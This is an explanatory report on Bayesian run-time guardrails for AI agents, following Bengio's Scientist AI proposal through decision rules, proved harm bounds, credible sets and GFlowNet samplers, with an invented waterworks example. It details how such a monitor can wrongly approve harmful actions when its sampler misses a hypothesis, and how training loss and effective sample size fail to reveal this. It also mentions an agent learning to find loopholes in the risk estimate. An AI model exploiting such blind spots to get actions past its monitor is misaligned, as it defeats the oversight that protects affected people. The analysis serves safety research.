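# Missed hypotheses in Bayesian AI safety guardrails

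## How does a Bayesian guardrail decide whether to block an action?

In AI safety, a guardrail is a procedure that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the estimated risk of harm is too high. The check happens at run time, before the system takes the action. A Bayesian guardrail estimates this risk using many competing hypotheses about how the world works, weighting each by its simplicity and how well it explains the evidence so far.

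The proposal comes mainly from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. He wants to put such a guardrail around AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals, but the guardrail itself would have no goals. He calls the checking system Scientist AI. It would explain observations and attach probabilities to answers, but take no actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists the guardrail as one of three uses for Scientist AI, along with speeding up science and studying whether anyone can build a safe superintelligence. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with philanthropic funding, is developing the system (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million for the work (LawZero, 2026). The system was still under construction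 in November, according to Be Giant.

In his May 2023 blog post *AI Scientists*, Bengio explained why actions should be checked at run time. Testers can try only a finite number of questions before release, and the deployed system then meets others. A guardrail has a smaller job because it only has to judge one action in one situation. People are too slow to judge every output, so software has to predict the consequences, and it can be wrong. Bengio most fears that the system will confidently rate a catastrophic action as perfectly fine.

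### Why keep more than one hypothesis

Bengio (2023), in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, illustrated the danger of acting on only one theory with a robot in front of two doors. Two equally likely theories fit everything the robot has seen. Under the first, people die if the robot goes left, and there is cake on the right. Under the second, the cake is on the left and nothing much happens on the right. If the robot settles on the second theory, it goes left for the cake. There is a 50 per cent chance that it settles on the second theory and a 50 per cent chance that the first is true, so people die with probability 25 per cent. A robot that considers both theories goes right, and at worst it gets no cake.

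Ordinary training tends to produce a system that represents only one theory. A network that fits the data gets the same score whether or not other explanations fit equally well, so training does not reward it for representing them too. More data may not help, because several causal models can fit infinitely many passive observations and still predict different results when someone intervenes. Some of the experiments that would distinguish between these models are impossible, such as moving the sun.

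A Bayesian guardrail keeps all the hypotheses and weighs them. A hypothesis here is a candidate account of how the world works that is precise enough to give probabilities to observations and to harm. It might be a computer program or a graph of causes and effects. Bengio's papers also call a hypothesis a "theory".

Each hypothesis starts with a prior, which is its probability before the data come in. Bengio wants simpler hypotheses to start higher. If the shortest description of a hypothesis takes L bits, its prior is proportional to 2 to the power of minus L, so every additional bit halves it and ten additional bits divide it by 1,024. Next comes the likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data that actually arrived. The posterior, the probability after taking the data into account, combines the two:

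P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / Z

Here h is a hypothesis, D is the data, and Z is the sum of P(h) × P(D | h) over all hypotheses. Dividing by Z makes the posteriors add up to one, and this step causes most of the practical trouble.

The following example and all its figures are invented. An AI agent runs a town's waterworks and proposes switching to a new disinfectant. Harm here means lead in the tap water. There are three hypotheses about how the chemical affects the mineral crust inside the town's old lead pipes. Under hypothesis A, it leaves the crust intact. Under B, it wears the crust down slightly in a few places. Under C, it dissolves the crust, and the bare pipes shed lead into the water.

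Suppose the priors are 0.50 for A and 0.25 each for B and C, and the plant's records are seven times as probable under A as under C, and five times as probable under B as under C. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 3.5 for A, 1.25 for B and 0.25 for C, a total of 5. Dividing by the total gives posteriors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so the records make C less probable but don't rule it out.

### Harm as a yes-or-no variable

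*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats harm as something that either happens or does not, so each hypothesis assigns a harm probability to every action. In the paper's simplest setting, the hypothesis gives the probability of each possible result of the action, and a safety specification gives the probability that such a result counts as harm. Multiplying these two probabilities for each result and adding up the products gives the action's harm probability under that hypothesis.

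People may disagree about what counts as harm. The 2024 paper leaves that ambiguity in the hypotheses, so two of them might describe the chemistry of the pipes in the same way but differ on whether a barely measurable trace of lead is a harm. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a February 2024 post, Bengio would rather have the system infer the plausible meanings of harm from human culture than learn them from human-labelled examples, because a network can easily fit such examples too closely. People could first specify in plain language which harms matter, through a democratic process or a text like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

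Finally, the guardrail needs a threshold, which is the harm probability above which it blocks an action. The 2024 paper calls this C, but this report calls it "the threshold" because the waterworks case already has a hypothesis C. People have to choose the threshold because mathematics doesn't determine it, and Bengio expects them to choose a tiny one for major harms. In the waterworks case it is 0.01. This and the other invented figures for the case are listed below.

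| Hypothesis | Posterior | Harm probability | Posterior × harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: crust stays intact | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B: crust wears slightly | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.0010 |
| C: crust dissolves | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.0400 |

The hypotheses give very different probabilities of harm. The guardrail has to turn these three probabilities into a single decision about whether to block the action, and Bengio's writings describe more than one way to do this.

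### Any plausible hypothesis, or the average of all

Under the stricter rule in the February 2024 post, the AI should not choose an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it would cause major harm, such as people's deaths. Here, a hypothesis is plausible if its exact posterior is above a stated cut-off, and it predicts harm if its harm probability is above the threshold. In the waterworks case, any cut-off below 0.05 keeps all three hypotheses. The highest harm probability among them is 0.80, which is above the 0.01 threshold, so the guardrail blocks the disinfectant.

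Bengio argues for this rule as follows. If an action is dangerous, the true hypothesis predicts harm. The true hypothesis is one of the plausible ones, so at least one plausible hypothesis predicts harm. Therefore, if no plausible hypothesis predicts harm, the action is safe. The argument doesn't require anyone to know which hypothesis is true. The 2024 paper makes the same point with a committee of wise people, one of whom holds the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. A majority vote can go wrong because the correct member may be outvoted, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk cannot be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct member's.

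The argument rests on two premises. The first is that the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones. Bengio supports this by assuming that the data are genuine and by placing no limit on the length or form of hypotheses, so the set should include a correct explanation, or at least the best one a human could conceive. The 2024 paper goes further and proves bounds on harm under stated conditions. The second premise is that the system has all the plausible hypotheses available. In the post, this is only a condition: a perfectly safe way to act would exist if an AI "somehow (implicitly, in practice)" kept track of them all.

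The averaging rule appears earlier in Bengio's writing, in the May 2023 post and again in the talk that December. Under this rule, the guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's harm probability by its posterior, adds up the products, and blocks the action if the sum exceeds the threshold. Statisticians call this sum the posterior predictive probability. In the waterworks case it is 0.0007 + 0.0010 + 0.0400 = 0.0417, about four times the threshold, so this rule also blocks the disinfectant. Nearly all of the sum comes from the hypothesis with the lowest posterior.

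An average is the natural choice for someone who wants the best single estimate of the risk, and it needs no cut-off for plausibility. But if the correct theory is the only one that predicts harm, the average can be very small, a problem Bengio himself raised in the talk. Suppose the waterworks figures change slightly, with the posterior of hypothesis C falling from 0.05 to 0.01 and the difference going to A. The average falls to 0.0097, just under the threshold, and the averaging rule approves the action. The maximum is still 0.80, so the stricter rule still blocks it, provided the cut-off for plausibility is below 0.01.

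The strict rule can be overcautious. It blocks a harmless action if even one simple hypothesis fits all the data but wrongly predicts that the action is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues put this overcaution first in their 2024 list of open problems.

The February 2024 post also contains a formula, and the formula does not quite match the rule in words. To find out whether an action is unsafe, the guardrail looks for a hypothesis h for which

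P(h, harm | a, c, D) > threshold

where a is the action and c the context. The left side is the probability that h is true and harm follows, which is the posterior multiplied by the harm probability: the last column of the table. Hypothesis C scores 0.04 there, so this test too blocks the disinfectant. But the average is the sum of that whole column, and no single entry can be larger than the sum. At the same threshold, then, the formula never blocks an action that averaging would approve. With the posterior of hypothesis C at 0.01, the product is 0.008 and the formula approves the disinfectant, although a plausible hypothesis gives an 80 per cent chance of lead in the water. A much lower threshold for the product would bring the formula closer to the words.

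The 2025 paper on Scientist AI does not settle on one rule. Its section on guardrails says that the guardrail should raise a warning if the probability of harm crosses a specified threshold, or if harm is plausible "under any reasonable interpretation of safety goals". The first condition is compatible with averaging, which the paper elsewhere says is how predictions should be made. The second sounds like the strict rule, but "any" refers to interpretations of the safety goals, whereas the February 2024 post considered hypotheses about the world in general. The paper's step-by-step description combines the two conditions. The system generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and compares that probability with a threshold. For the waterworks, this would mean caution about what "lead in the tap water" means,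 but the description does not specify how much caution to apply to the chemistry of the pipes.

### Where the hypotheses come from

All of these rules assume the posteriors are known, but nobody can compute them exactly for any serious model of the world, because that requires Z. Scoring one hypothesis is laborious but feasible, since it means multiplying the prior by the likelihood, which takes one pass through the data. Computing Z requires that score for every hypothesis. In the 2024 paper's toy experiment, a hypothesis is a string of ten zeros and ones, so a computer can go through all 1,024 of them. With strings of a hundred digits, there would be about 10^30 hypotheses. Bengio has in mind computer programs of unlimited length, and there are infinitely many of those.

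The 2025 paper illustrates the same asymmetry in everyday reasoning with the example of wet grass. It is easy to say how probable wet grass is given rain. The probability of rain given wet grass is harder to judge because it depends on every other way grass gets wet, including snow, sleet and a neighbour's sprinkler. Reasoning from evidence back to its causes means summing over all the alternatives, and their number grows exponentially with the number of things that might vary.

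The usual solution is to sample hypotheses, drawing each with probability equal to its posterior. A perfect sampler for the waterworks would draw hypothesis A about 70 times in 100 and hypothesis C about 5 times. With enough draws, the guardrail can use the sample to estimate the average or to find the most alarming hypothesis.

Bengio and colleagues picture the space of hypotheses as a landscape in which altitude represents probability. Each mountain is a mode, which is a hypothesis or a cluster of similar hypotheses with high posterior probability. Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older family of sampling methods, moves through the landscape in small random steps that favour higher ground. If the mountains are narrow and far apart, it can stay around one of them for an extremely long time before reaching the next.

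Bengio prefers amortized inference, which means training a neural network once, with a lot of computation, so that it can then quickly draw samples for each new question. He hopes the network will also generalise. In the talk he showed three bumps placed so that a fourth would complete the pattern, and argued that a network that had sampled from the three could guess the fourth without having sampled there. If the bumps follow no pattern, the network has nothing to generalise from, and he conceded that it would then do as badly as the random walk.

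His group's preferred sampler is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It builds an object step by step, for instance a causal graph one arrow at a time, and training pushes it to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a given score. If the score is prior times likelihood, the ideal GFlowNet draws from the posterior. In its simplest form the training condition is

q(h) × Ẑ = P(h) × P(D | h)

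where q(h) is the probability that the sampler produces h, and Ẑ is the network's running estimate of Z. Training picks a hypothesis, compares the logarithms of the two sides, and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference. Suppose the two sides match for every hypothesis. The values of q add up to one, so summing the left side over all hypotheses gives Ẑ, while summing the right side gives Z. Hence Ẑ equals Z, and q is exactly the posterior. The network has done the impossible sum without ever writing it out.

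That proof requires a match for every hypothesis, but training can visit only some of them. Bengio said in 2023 that nothing guarantees that the network will cover all the modes. The 2025 paper compares the trainer to a visually impaired person who has to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. It adds that researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in narrow domains, using much smaller networks than the leading AI systems use.

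Suppose the waterworks guardrail's sampler never found hypothesis C. Every draw is then A or B, and their shares must add up to one, so A rises from 0.70 to about 0.74 and B from 0.25 to about 0.26. The average harm probability is now (0.0007 + 0.0010) / 0.95, or about 0.0018, which is less than a fifth of the threshold. The maximum is 0.004, less than half the threshold. Both the averaging rule and the strict rule approve the disinfectant, and the town makes the switch even though the exact calculation gives a 4 per cent chance of lead in its water.

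## What do the proved harm bounds guarantee, and under what conditions?

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which Bengio and colleagues published in its final form at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, works out what the guardrail could guarantee if sampler error were absent and it had every hypothesis and every posterior exactly right. The oracle in the title is an imagined device that supplies exact posteriors.

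In the paper's analogy of a committee of wise people, the most pessimistic member's estimate is a safe upper limit on the risk. Real theories, however, are not equally credible, and an infinite set of them will always include one that predicts disaster, so the paper uses posteriors to decide which theories' estimates count. It proves one set of results for independent data and another for data of any kind. Both put an upper limit on the harm probability under the true hypothesis, which is the probability the guardrail would use if that hypothesis were known. The limits hold only with some probability or after enough data, and a more reliable limit is usually looser.

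### Independent data

In the easier setting, each observation is a separate draw from one fixed distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die. The hypotheses form a finite or infinite list that includes the true hypothesis, which has a prior above zero. No two hypotheses give the same probabilities to the data.

Under these conditions, the posterior of the true hypothesis tends to one as data accumulate (Proposition 3.1). After some number N of observations, the truth therefore has the highest posterior and keeps it. The proof uses Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem that if the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior converges on it with probability one. Every hypothesis with a prior above zero has a positive chance of being drawn, so convergence must have probability one whichever of them is true. The argument fails for a continuum of hypotheses. If the disinfectant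 could dissolve the crust at any speed, for example, each exact speed would have a prior of zero.

Proposition 3.3 turns this into a limit on harm. Let t be the true hypothesis and H(h) the harm probability of the proposed action under hypothesis h. Let m be the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Once the truth has the highest posterior, two inequalities hold:

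P(t | D) × H(m) ≥ P(m | D) × H(m)

P(m | D) × H(m) ≥ P(t | D) × H(t)

No hypothesis has a higher posterior than the true one, t, so P(t | D) × H(m) ≥ P(m | D) × H(m). Because m has the largest product of posterior and harm probability, P(m | D) × H(m) ≥ P(t | D) × H(t). Together these give P(t | D) × H(m) ≥ P(t | D) × H(t), and dividing by P(t | D) leaves H(m) ≥ H(t). So if the harm probability under m is below the threshold, the true harm probability is too.

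In the waterworks case, hypothesis C has the largest product, 0.04, and a harm probability of 0.80, so the guardrail blocks the disinfectant. Unlike in Bengio's February 2024 formula, the product only selects the hypothesis, and the guardrail then compares that hypothesis's harm probability with the threshold. The rule therefore still blocks the disinfectant when the posterior of C falls to 0.01, whereas the formula approved it.

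The weak point is that the theorem doesn't give the size of N, so the town has to decide now without knowing whether its data have passed it. Suppose the posterior of C were 0.001, with the difference going to A. C's product would be 0.0008, just under the 0.0010 of hypothesis B, so the rule would select B, use its harm probability of 0.004 and approve the disinfectant. If C is true, that figure is too low by a factor of 200. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because enough further independent data would eventually lead the rule to select C.

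How long this takes depends on how differently the hypotheses predict the data. With each observation, the logarithm of the ratio of the true hypothesis's posterior probability to a rival's grows on average by the relative entropy between their predictions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Two hypotheses can give almost the same probabilities to the plant's past records but make completely different predictions about a chemical that nobody has yet put in the pipes. If one of them is true, the ratio grows very slowly. If they give exactly the same probabilities to the records, the proposition doesn't apply, because it requires that no two hypotheses give the same probabilities to the data.

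### Data that depend on each other

Data from a waterworks are not independent, because today's lead reading resembles yesterday's and the agent's decisions affect what the plant records tomorrow. Bengio and colleagues call the assumption of independence unrealistic and drop it in the second half of the paper. They also allow two hypotheses to make the same predictions, so the true hypothesis may never have the highest posterior, because a rival can match it on every future observation. They can still prove that the posterior of the true hypothesis is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior.

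The proof tracks W, which is one divided by the posterior probability of the true hypothesis. When W is large, the data have made the true hypothesis look improbable. Lemma 4.1 shows that W is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never higher than its current one.

In the waterworks example, suppose C is true and its posterior is 0.05, so W is 20. The plant runs a new test that comes out positive with probability 0.5 under C and 0.1 under A and B. A positive result raises the posterior of C to about 0.21 and cuts W to 4.8. A negative result lowers the posterior to about 0.028 and raises W to 35.2. Because C is true, the two results are equally likely, so the expected value of W after the test is 20, the same as before it.

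This works for any test. Each result multiplies W by the combined probability that the weighted hypotheses assigned to it, divided by its true probability. The true probabilities cancel in the average over results, leaving the combined probabilities, which add up to at most one.

Jean Ville's 1939 inequality limits how likely such a quantity is to grow large. If a supermartingale cannot go below zero, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. The paper compares W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a one-in-ten chance of ever rising tenfold, an investor could make money on average by buying the stock and selling it when it reached that price.

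Applying this to W gives Proposition 4.2. For any failure probability δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior, however much data arrive. In the waterworks, C has a prior of 0.25. If C is true and δ is 0.1, then before any data arrive, there is at most a 10 per cent chance that they will ever push C's posterior below 0.025.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as "quite tight" in practice, and Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the bound in Proposition 4.2 is nearly tight. In their example, a particular first observation is certain under a false hypothesis but has only probability δ under the true one. With probability δ, that observation occurs, and if the true hypothesis started with a small prior, its posterior falls to roughly δ times that prior.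 No later data can reverse this drop, because the two hypotheses agree about everything after the first observation.

Proposition 4.3 gives a first limit on harm from this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability is no higher than the largest product of a hypothesis's posterior and its harm probability, divided by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. For the waterworks, with δ at 0.1 and C true, the limit is 0.04 / (0.1 × 0.25), which is 1.6. This limit is useless because no probability exceeds 1, and the paper warns that this can happen. By the same calculation, to keep the true harm probability under 0.01, the threshold in the February 2024 formula would have to be low enough to block any action with a product above 0.00025. Hypothesis A, under which the chemical is almost harmless, has a product of 0.0007, which would be enough on its own to block the action.

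### The credible set

The paper's strongest result uses a shortlist of hypotheses, the credible set. To build it, put the hypotheses in order of posterior, highest first, and call them h1, h2 and so on. Choose a number α between zero and one. The hypothesis hn belongs to the set if

P(hn | D) ≥ α × [P(h1 | D) + … + P(hn | D)]

To be in the set, a hypothesis therefore needs at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all hypotheses ranked above it. The guardrail blocks an action if any hypothesis in the set gives it a harm probability above the threshold. This is the strict rule from the February 2024 post, with an exact definition of "plausible".

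| Hypothesis | Posterior | Running total | Share of running total | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: crust stays intact | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| B: crust wears slightly | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.004 |
| C: crust dissolves | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Hypothesis C belongs to the set only if α is at most 0.05. At α = 0.05, the highest harm probability in the set is 0.80, and the guardrail blocks the disinfectant. At α = 0.1, the set contains only A and B, so the highest harm probability is 0.004. The guardrail then approves the disinfectant, even though it considered every hypothesis and every posterior is exact.

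By Proposition 4.4, if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth is in the credible set at every moment. The proof uses Proposition 4.2, by which the posterior of the truth stays above α with that probability. The running total never exceeds one, so any hypothesis with a posterior of at least α is in the set. Proposition 4.5 follows because, if the truth is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one.

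All three waterworks hypotheses have priors of at least 0.25. For 90 per cent assurance, α must therefore be below 0.025, and any such α includes C. An α of 0.1 meets the condition for C only if δ is above 0.4, which means less than 60 per cent assurance. The mistaken approval resulted from a badly chosen α, which people could have avoided by doing this calculation beforehand.

The guarantee covers all times and all actions together. Even if an agent proposes a million actions to find one that is wrongly approved, δ stays the same, because the guarantee can fail only if the true hypothesis drops out of the set. But an approved action may still carry a risk up to the threshold, and these risks add up. If the risks are independent, a hundred actions that each have a true harm probability of 0.01 have about a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once.

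With an infinite list of hypotheses, choosing α is much harder because there is no smallest prior. Someone has to guess the prior of the true hypothesis without knowing which one it is. Under Bengio's simplicity prior, a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of around 10^-30, so 90 per cent assurance requires an α below roughly 10^-31. A realistic hypothesis about the world would take far more than 100 bits, so α would have to be far smaller still.

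The credible set comes from an earlier paper on a system that learns to imitate a person and asks them for help when its models of them disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, name two main weaknesses of their results. The list of models has to include the truth, and α has to be set correctly, which requires an estimate of the truth's prior. They give no general guidance for making that estimate. In their toy example, the system imitates a travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients. It has about half a million models of her and an α of 10^-14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it averaged about 487 requests for help per run, and no client left. So a tiny α can be practical if the system has someone to ask and the answers quickly rule out the wrong models.

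*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses the same mathematics but avoids guessing the truth's prior. It keeps every hypothesis whose posterior is more than δ times its own prior, and the truth stays in this set with probability at least 1 − δ. For the waterworks at δ = 0.1, the cut-off for C is 0.025, so C stays in. The method was meant for problems with a limited number of possible answers, such as estimating how many green balls are in an urn, and would be a poor fit for Bengio's unlimited computer programs. For any program that explains the data well, there is a longer one that explains them equally well and also predicts that the next action will be a disaster. Its low prior doesn't exclude it, because the test compares each posterior only with its own prior. The guardrail would then block everything. The credible set, by contrast, is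 always finite, since each new member has to add at least a fixed proportion to the running total. If the top hypothesis has a posterior of 0.70 and α is 0.01, the set can have at most 36 members.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, a standard toy problem called a bandit. Each arm has a visible label of ten random zeros and ones, and a hidden random string of the same length determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its label and the hidden string both have a one, and random noise varies each reward around that average. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden strings is a hypothesis, and all have the same prior. The agent updates its posterior after each reward and favours arms with higher expected rewards.

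The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit. The researchers set this limit at the average reward of the best arm across many random machines. An arm whose average reward equals the limit causes an explosion half the time. An agent seeking high rewards is therefore drawn to the dangerous arms. The researchers compare this to a company whose profits conflict with safety. An episode ends after 25 steps, after an explosion, or when the guardrail blocks every arm.

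The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails at several thresholds. The first guardrail used the rule from Proposition 3.3, whose assumptions don't hold here. The second used the credible set from Proposition 4.5 with various values of α. The third used the average over all the hypotheses. Unlike the others, the fourth was given the hidden string and used the true harm probability.

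In this experiment, the credible-set guardrail had no clear advantage over simple averaging. With α close to zero, it blocked almost every action even at the higher thresholds, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, it blocked very little and the machine often exploded. In between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. The rule from Proposition 3.3 was about as cautious as the credible set with a small α.

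A threshold of 0.1 was too high even for the cheating guardrail, which uses the true hypothesis. It had a high rate of explosions because a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 steps amounts to a 93 per cent risk over the episode.

In a separate test without a guardrail or explosions, the researchers used the highest harm probability in the credible set as an estimate and checked how often it was at least as high as the true one. Each hidden string has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. For larger values of α, the estimate was still high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. This overall rate is misleading because it came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

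The bandit experiment shows how the decision rules perform when the posteriors are correct. It used no neural sampler, so it could not miss a mode of the posterior. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, his August 2024 summary of the paper, Bengio calls the experimental settings "toy settings where the Bayesian calculations can be made exactly". A guardrail that finds its hypotheses by sampling can also miss some of them, and the bandit results don't measure that risk.

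### The conditions, and what the paper leaves open

Apart from some technical requirements on the probability distributions, the guarantee in Proposition 4.5 depends on these conditions:

- The hypotheses form a finite or infinite list that includes the true one, with a prior above zero.
- The data come from the process that the true hypothesis describes.
- Harm is a yes-or-no event, and the true hypothesis captures what people meant by it. The paper leaves to future work how to produce data that carry information about harm.
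- α is smaller than δ times the prior of the truth.
- The posteriors are exact, and the guardrail finds the highest harm probability in the whole credible set.

Proposition 3.3 has no α, but in addition to the other conditions, it requires independent data, hypotheses that all predict the data differently, and more than N observations.

The paper ends with six open problems. The first is overcaution, for which it suggests a human mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Two others concern what goes into the hypotheses. One is to find bounds that work with partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, because a complete theory of the world is too large to handle. The other is to turn a safety rule in ordinary language into something with a probability, since people can't label enough examples by hand.

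The other three problems concern computation, and a sampler that misses hypotheses makes all of them worse. The guardrail has to estimate the posteriors efficiently, which the authors expect amortized inference to make possible. It then has to search, while the agent waits, for a hypothesis that is both plausible and alarming. They suggest adjusting the sampler's "temperature", which controls how strongly it concentrates on high-scoring hypotheses. Finally, the network itself makes errors, and the authors ask, "How do we conservatively correct for the potentially dangerous errors made by this predictor?" They worry in particular that the agent could learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

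The stricter rule is also harder to approximate. Bengio and colleagues write that approximating the credible set is "much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone". One reason is that the set can depend on very rare hypotheses. If a hypothesis has a posterior of 0.0001, even a perfect sampler needs about 30,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once. Leaving it out changes the average harm probability by about 0.0001 at most, but can lower the maximum from nearly one to nearly zero.

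Bengio's August 2024 summary is more optimistic. He argues that with more computing power the estimates can converge on the true posteriors, so a more powerful AI could be safer. But convergence in the limit doesn't bound the error of a particular network after a given amount of training. LawZero's newer safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), doesn't bound this error either. It bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way, but excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also leaves open whether even the exact posterior would account for the relevant hazards.

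When a sampler never finds hypothesis C, that is an unintentional error of this kind. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 or to 10^-31 would still leave only A and B in the credible set.

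## Why does a missed hypothesis give no warning?

When the waterworks sampler never produces hypothesis C, both decision rules approve the disinfectant. An engineer checking the system beforehand would look at the training loss, the quality of the sampler's draws and the error bars on the estimated risk. All of these can look perfect because they are computed only from the hypotheses the sampler does produce.

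### Three kinds of sampler error

In his February 2024 post, Bengio distinguished between missed modes, spurious modes and slightly wrong probabilities. A sampler misses a mode when it almost never produces a hypothesis with a high exact posterior. It has a spurious mode when it often produces an incorrect hypothesis. Its probabilities are slightly wrong when it produces the right hypotheses a little too often or too rarely.

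Small errors in the network's probabilities are the easiest to deal with. More training corrects them, and the training error shows roughly how large they are, so the guardrail can allow for them. If the network puts an action's harm probability at 0.008, give or take 0.003, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 should block the action, because the probability could be as high as 0.011. In the 2025 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues call this "computational uncertainty" because more computation reduces it without new data.

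Bengio doesn't worry much about spurious modes either, because a false hypothesis that predicts catastrophe makes the guardrail too cautious but leaves the true hypothesis in the set. That is right for the strict rule, but under the averaging rule a spurious mode can also make the guardrail less cautious. If a false hypothesis that predicts no harm took up 80 per cent of the draws in the waterworks case, the average would fall from 0.0417 to 0.0083, and the guardrail would approve the disinfectant. This error is easy to catch because the sampler produces the false hypothesis, so the computer can multiply that hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and find that the result is far too low for a hypothesis that turns up so often.

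Bengio calls missed modes the "really serious danger" because they can make the guardrail confidently wrong about harm. He expects such errors to be less frequent than in a system that holds only one hypothesis. If someone typed in hypothesis C, the computer could score it, find that the network had given it far too little probability, and correct the network. But the sampler never draws C, so nothing triggers this check.

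In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a visually impaired person who searches for mountains with an altimeter. If the person has found a mountain but not quite its peak, they can take more readings nearby and climb. A mountain on another continent doesn't affect those readings. The person may guess where it is from patterns in the terrain, or stumble on it, but can't be sure of finding every mountain without visiting every spot. Bengio and colleagues compare this to science, where nobody may realise that a better theory exists until someone thinks of it.

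### How the training loss can be zero

In its simple form, which is enough here, a GFlowNet's training loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of q(h) × Ẑ and P(h) × P(D | h), where q(h) is the probability that the sampler produces hypothesis h and Ẑ is the network's estimate of Z. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced the full version, which also covers hypotheses that the network can build in several orders, such as a causal graph whose arrows can be added in any order.

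In the waterworks case, Z is 5. Suppose the sampler draws A and B in exactly the right proportions but never draws C, and the network's estimate of Z has converged to 4.75.

| Hypothesis | q(h) | q(h) × 4.75 | Prior × likelihood | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: crust stays intact | 0.737 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0 |
| B: crust wears slightly | 0.263 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| C: crust dissolves | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | infinite |

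If training uses only the sampler's own draws, the computer never calculates the last row. The loss is zero on every hypothesis it checks, so training makes no further corrections.

The same thing happens whatever the sampler misses. Let m be the missed mass, the total posterior probability of the missed hypotheses. If the sampler draws the others in the right proportions, q(h) is P(h | D) / (1 − m) for each of them. If the network's constant Ẑ is (1 − m) × Z, then q(h) × Ẑ equals P(h | D) × Z, which is P(h) × P(D | h). The lower constant cancels the increase in q(h), which hides the missing probability. Here the network's constant is 0.95 of the true one, but nobody can tell it is too low because nobody knows Z.

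*Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If a network's average loss on its own draws is zero, then, under a mild technical condition, its implied scores are correct for everything it can produce and zero for everything else.

Real networks rarely give any hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has almost the same effect. Suppose the sampler produces C once in a billion draws. The loss on C is then very large, about 316, but C is drawn so rarely that it adds only about 0.0000003 to the average loss. A training run of a million draws has a 0.1 per cent chance of including C.

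Dall'Antonia and colleagues describe how training can make this worse. The network first learns the hypotheses that are easy to reach, then draws them more often, and the loss on them falls towards zero. Any remaining training signal has to come from the hard-to-reach hypotheses, but they contribute less as the probability of drawing them falls. In *Mixture of GFlowNets*, which Bengio co-wrote, Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the training condition can fail badly on undiscovered modes while the measured loss "looks converged".

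### Other checks on the sampler's draws

The standard statistical check for a sampler uses importance weights. A draw's weight is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sampler's probability of drawing it. If the sampler is perfect, all the weights are equal. Hypotheses that it draws too rarely get weights that are too large. The effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of draws, measures how equal the weights are, and a value of 1 means that every draw is as good as one from the exact posterior.

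For the sampler that never finds C, the weight of A is 3.5 / 0.737 and the weight of B is 1.25 / 0.263. Both are 4.75, so the effective sample size is 1, the best possible score. A slightly better sampler that finds C once in a thousand draws gives C a weight of 250. With enough draws, its effective sample size is about 0.29, so the check scores it much worse than the sampler that misses C.

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proved that a sampler that is exact on part of a distribution and never samples outside it always has a perfect effective sample size, however large the missing part is. In a test on a distribution with eight separate clusters, a sampler that reproduced one cluster exactly had an effective sample size of about 0.99, although it missed 87 per cent of the probability. Xu built that sampler on purpose, but some trained networks that covered two of the eight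 clusters also scored high, between 0.91 and 0.97, while missing 78 to 87 per cent.

The average weight is more informative. Xu showed that it estimates Z multiplied by the share of probability that the sampler covers. In the waterworks case, this product is 4.75. Comparing it with a reliable estimate of Z from another method would therefore reveal the missing 5 per cent, but the other method would have to find C itself. When Xu gave a reference method too little computing time, it underestimated Z, and the missing probability came out as exactly zero.

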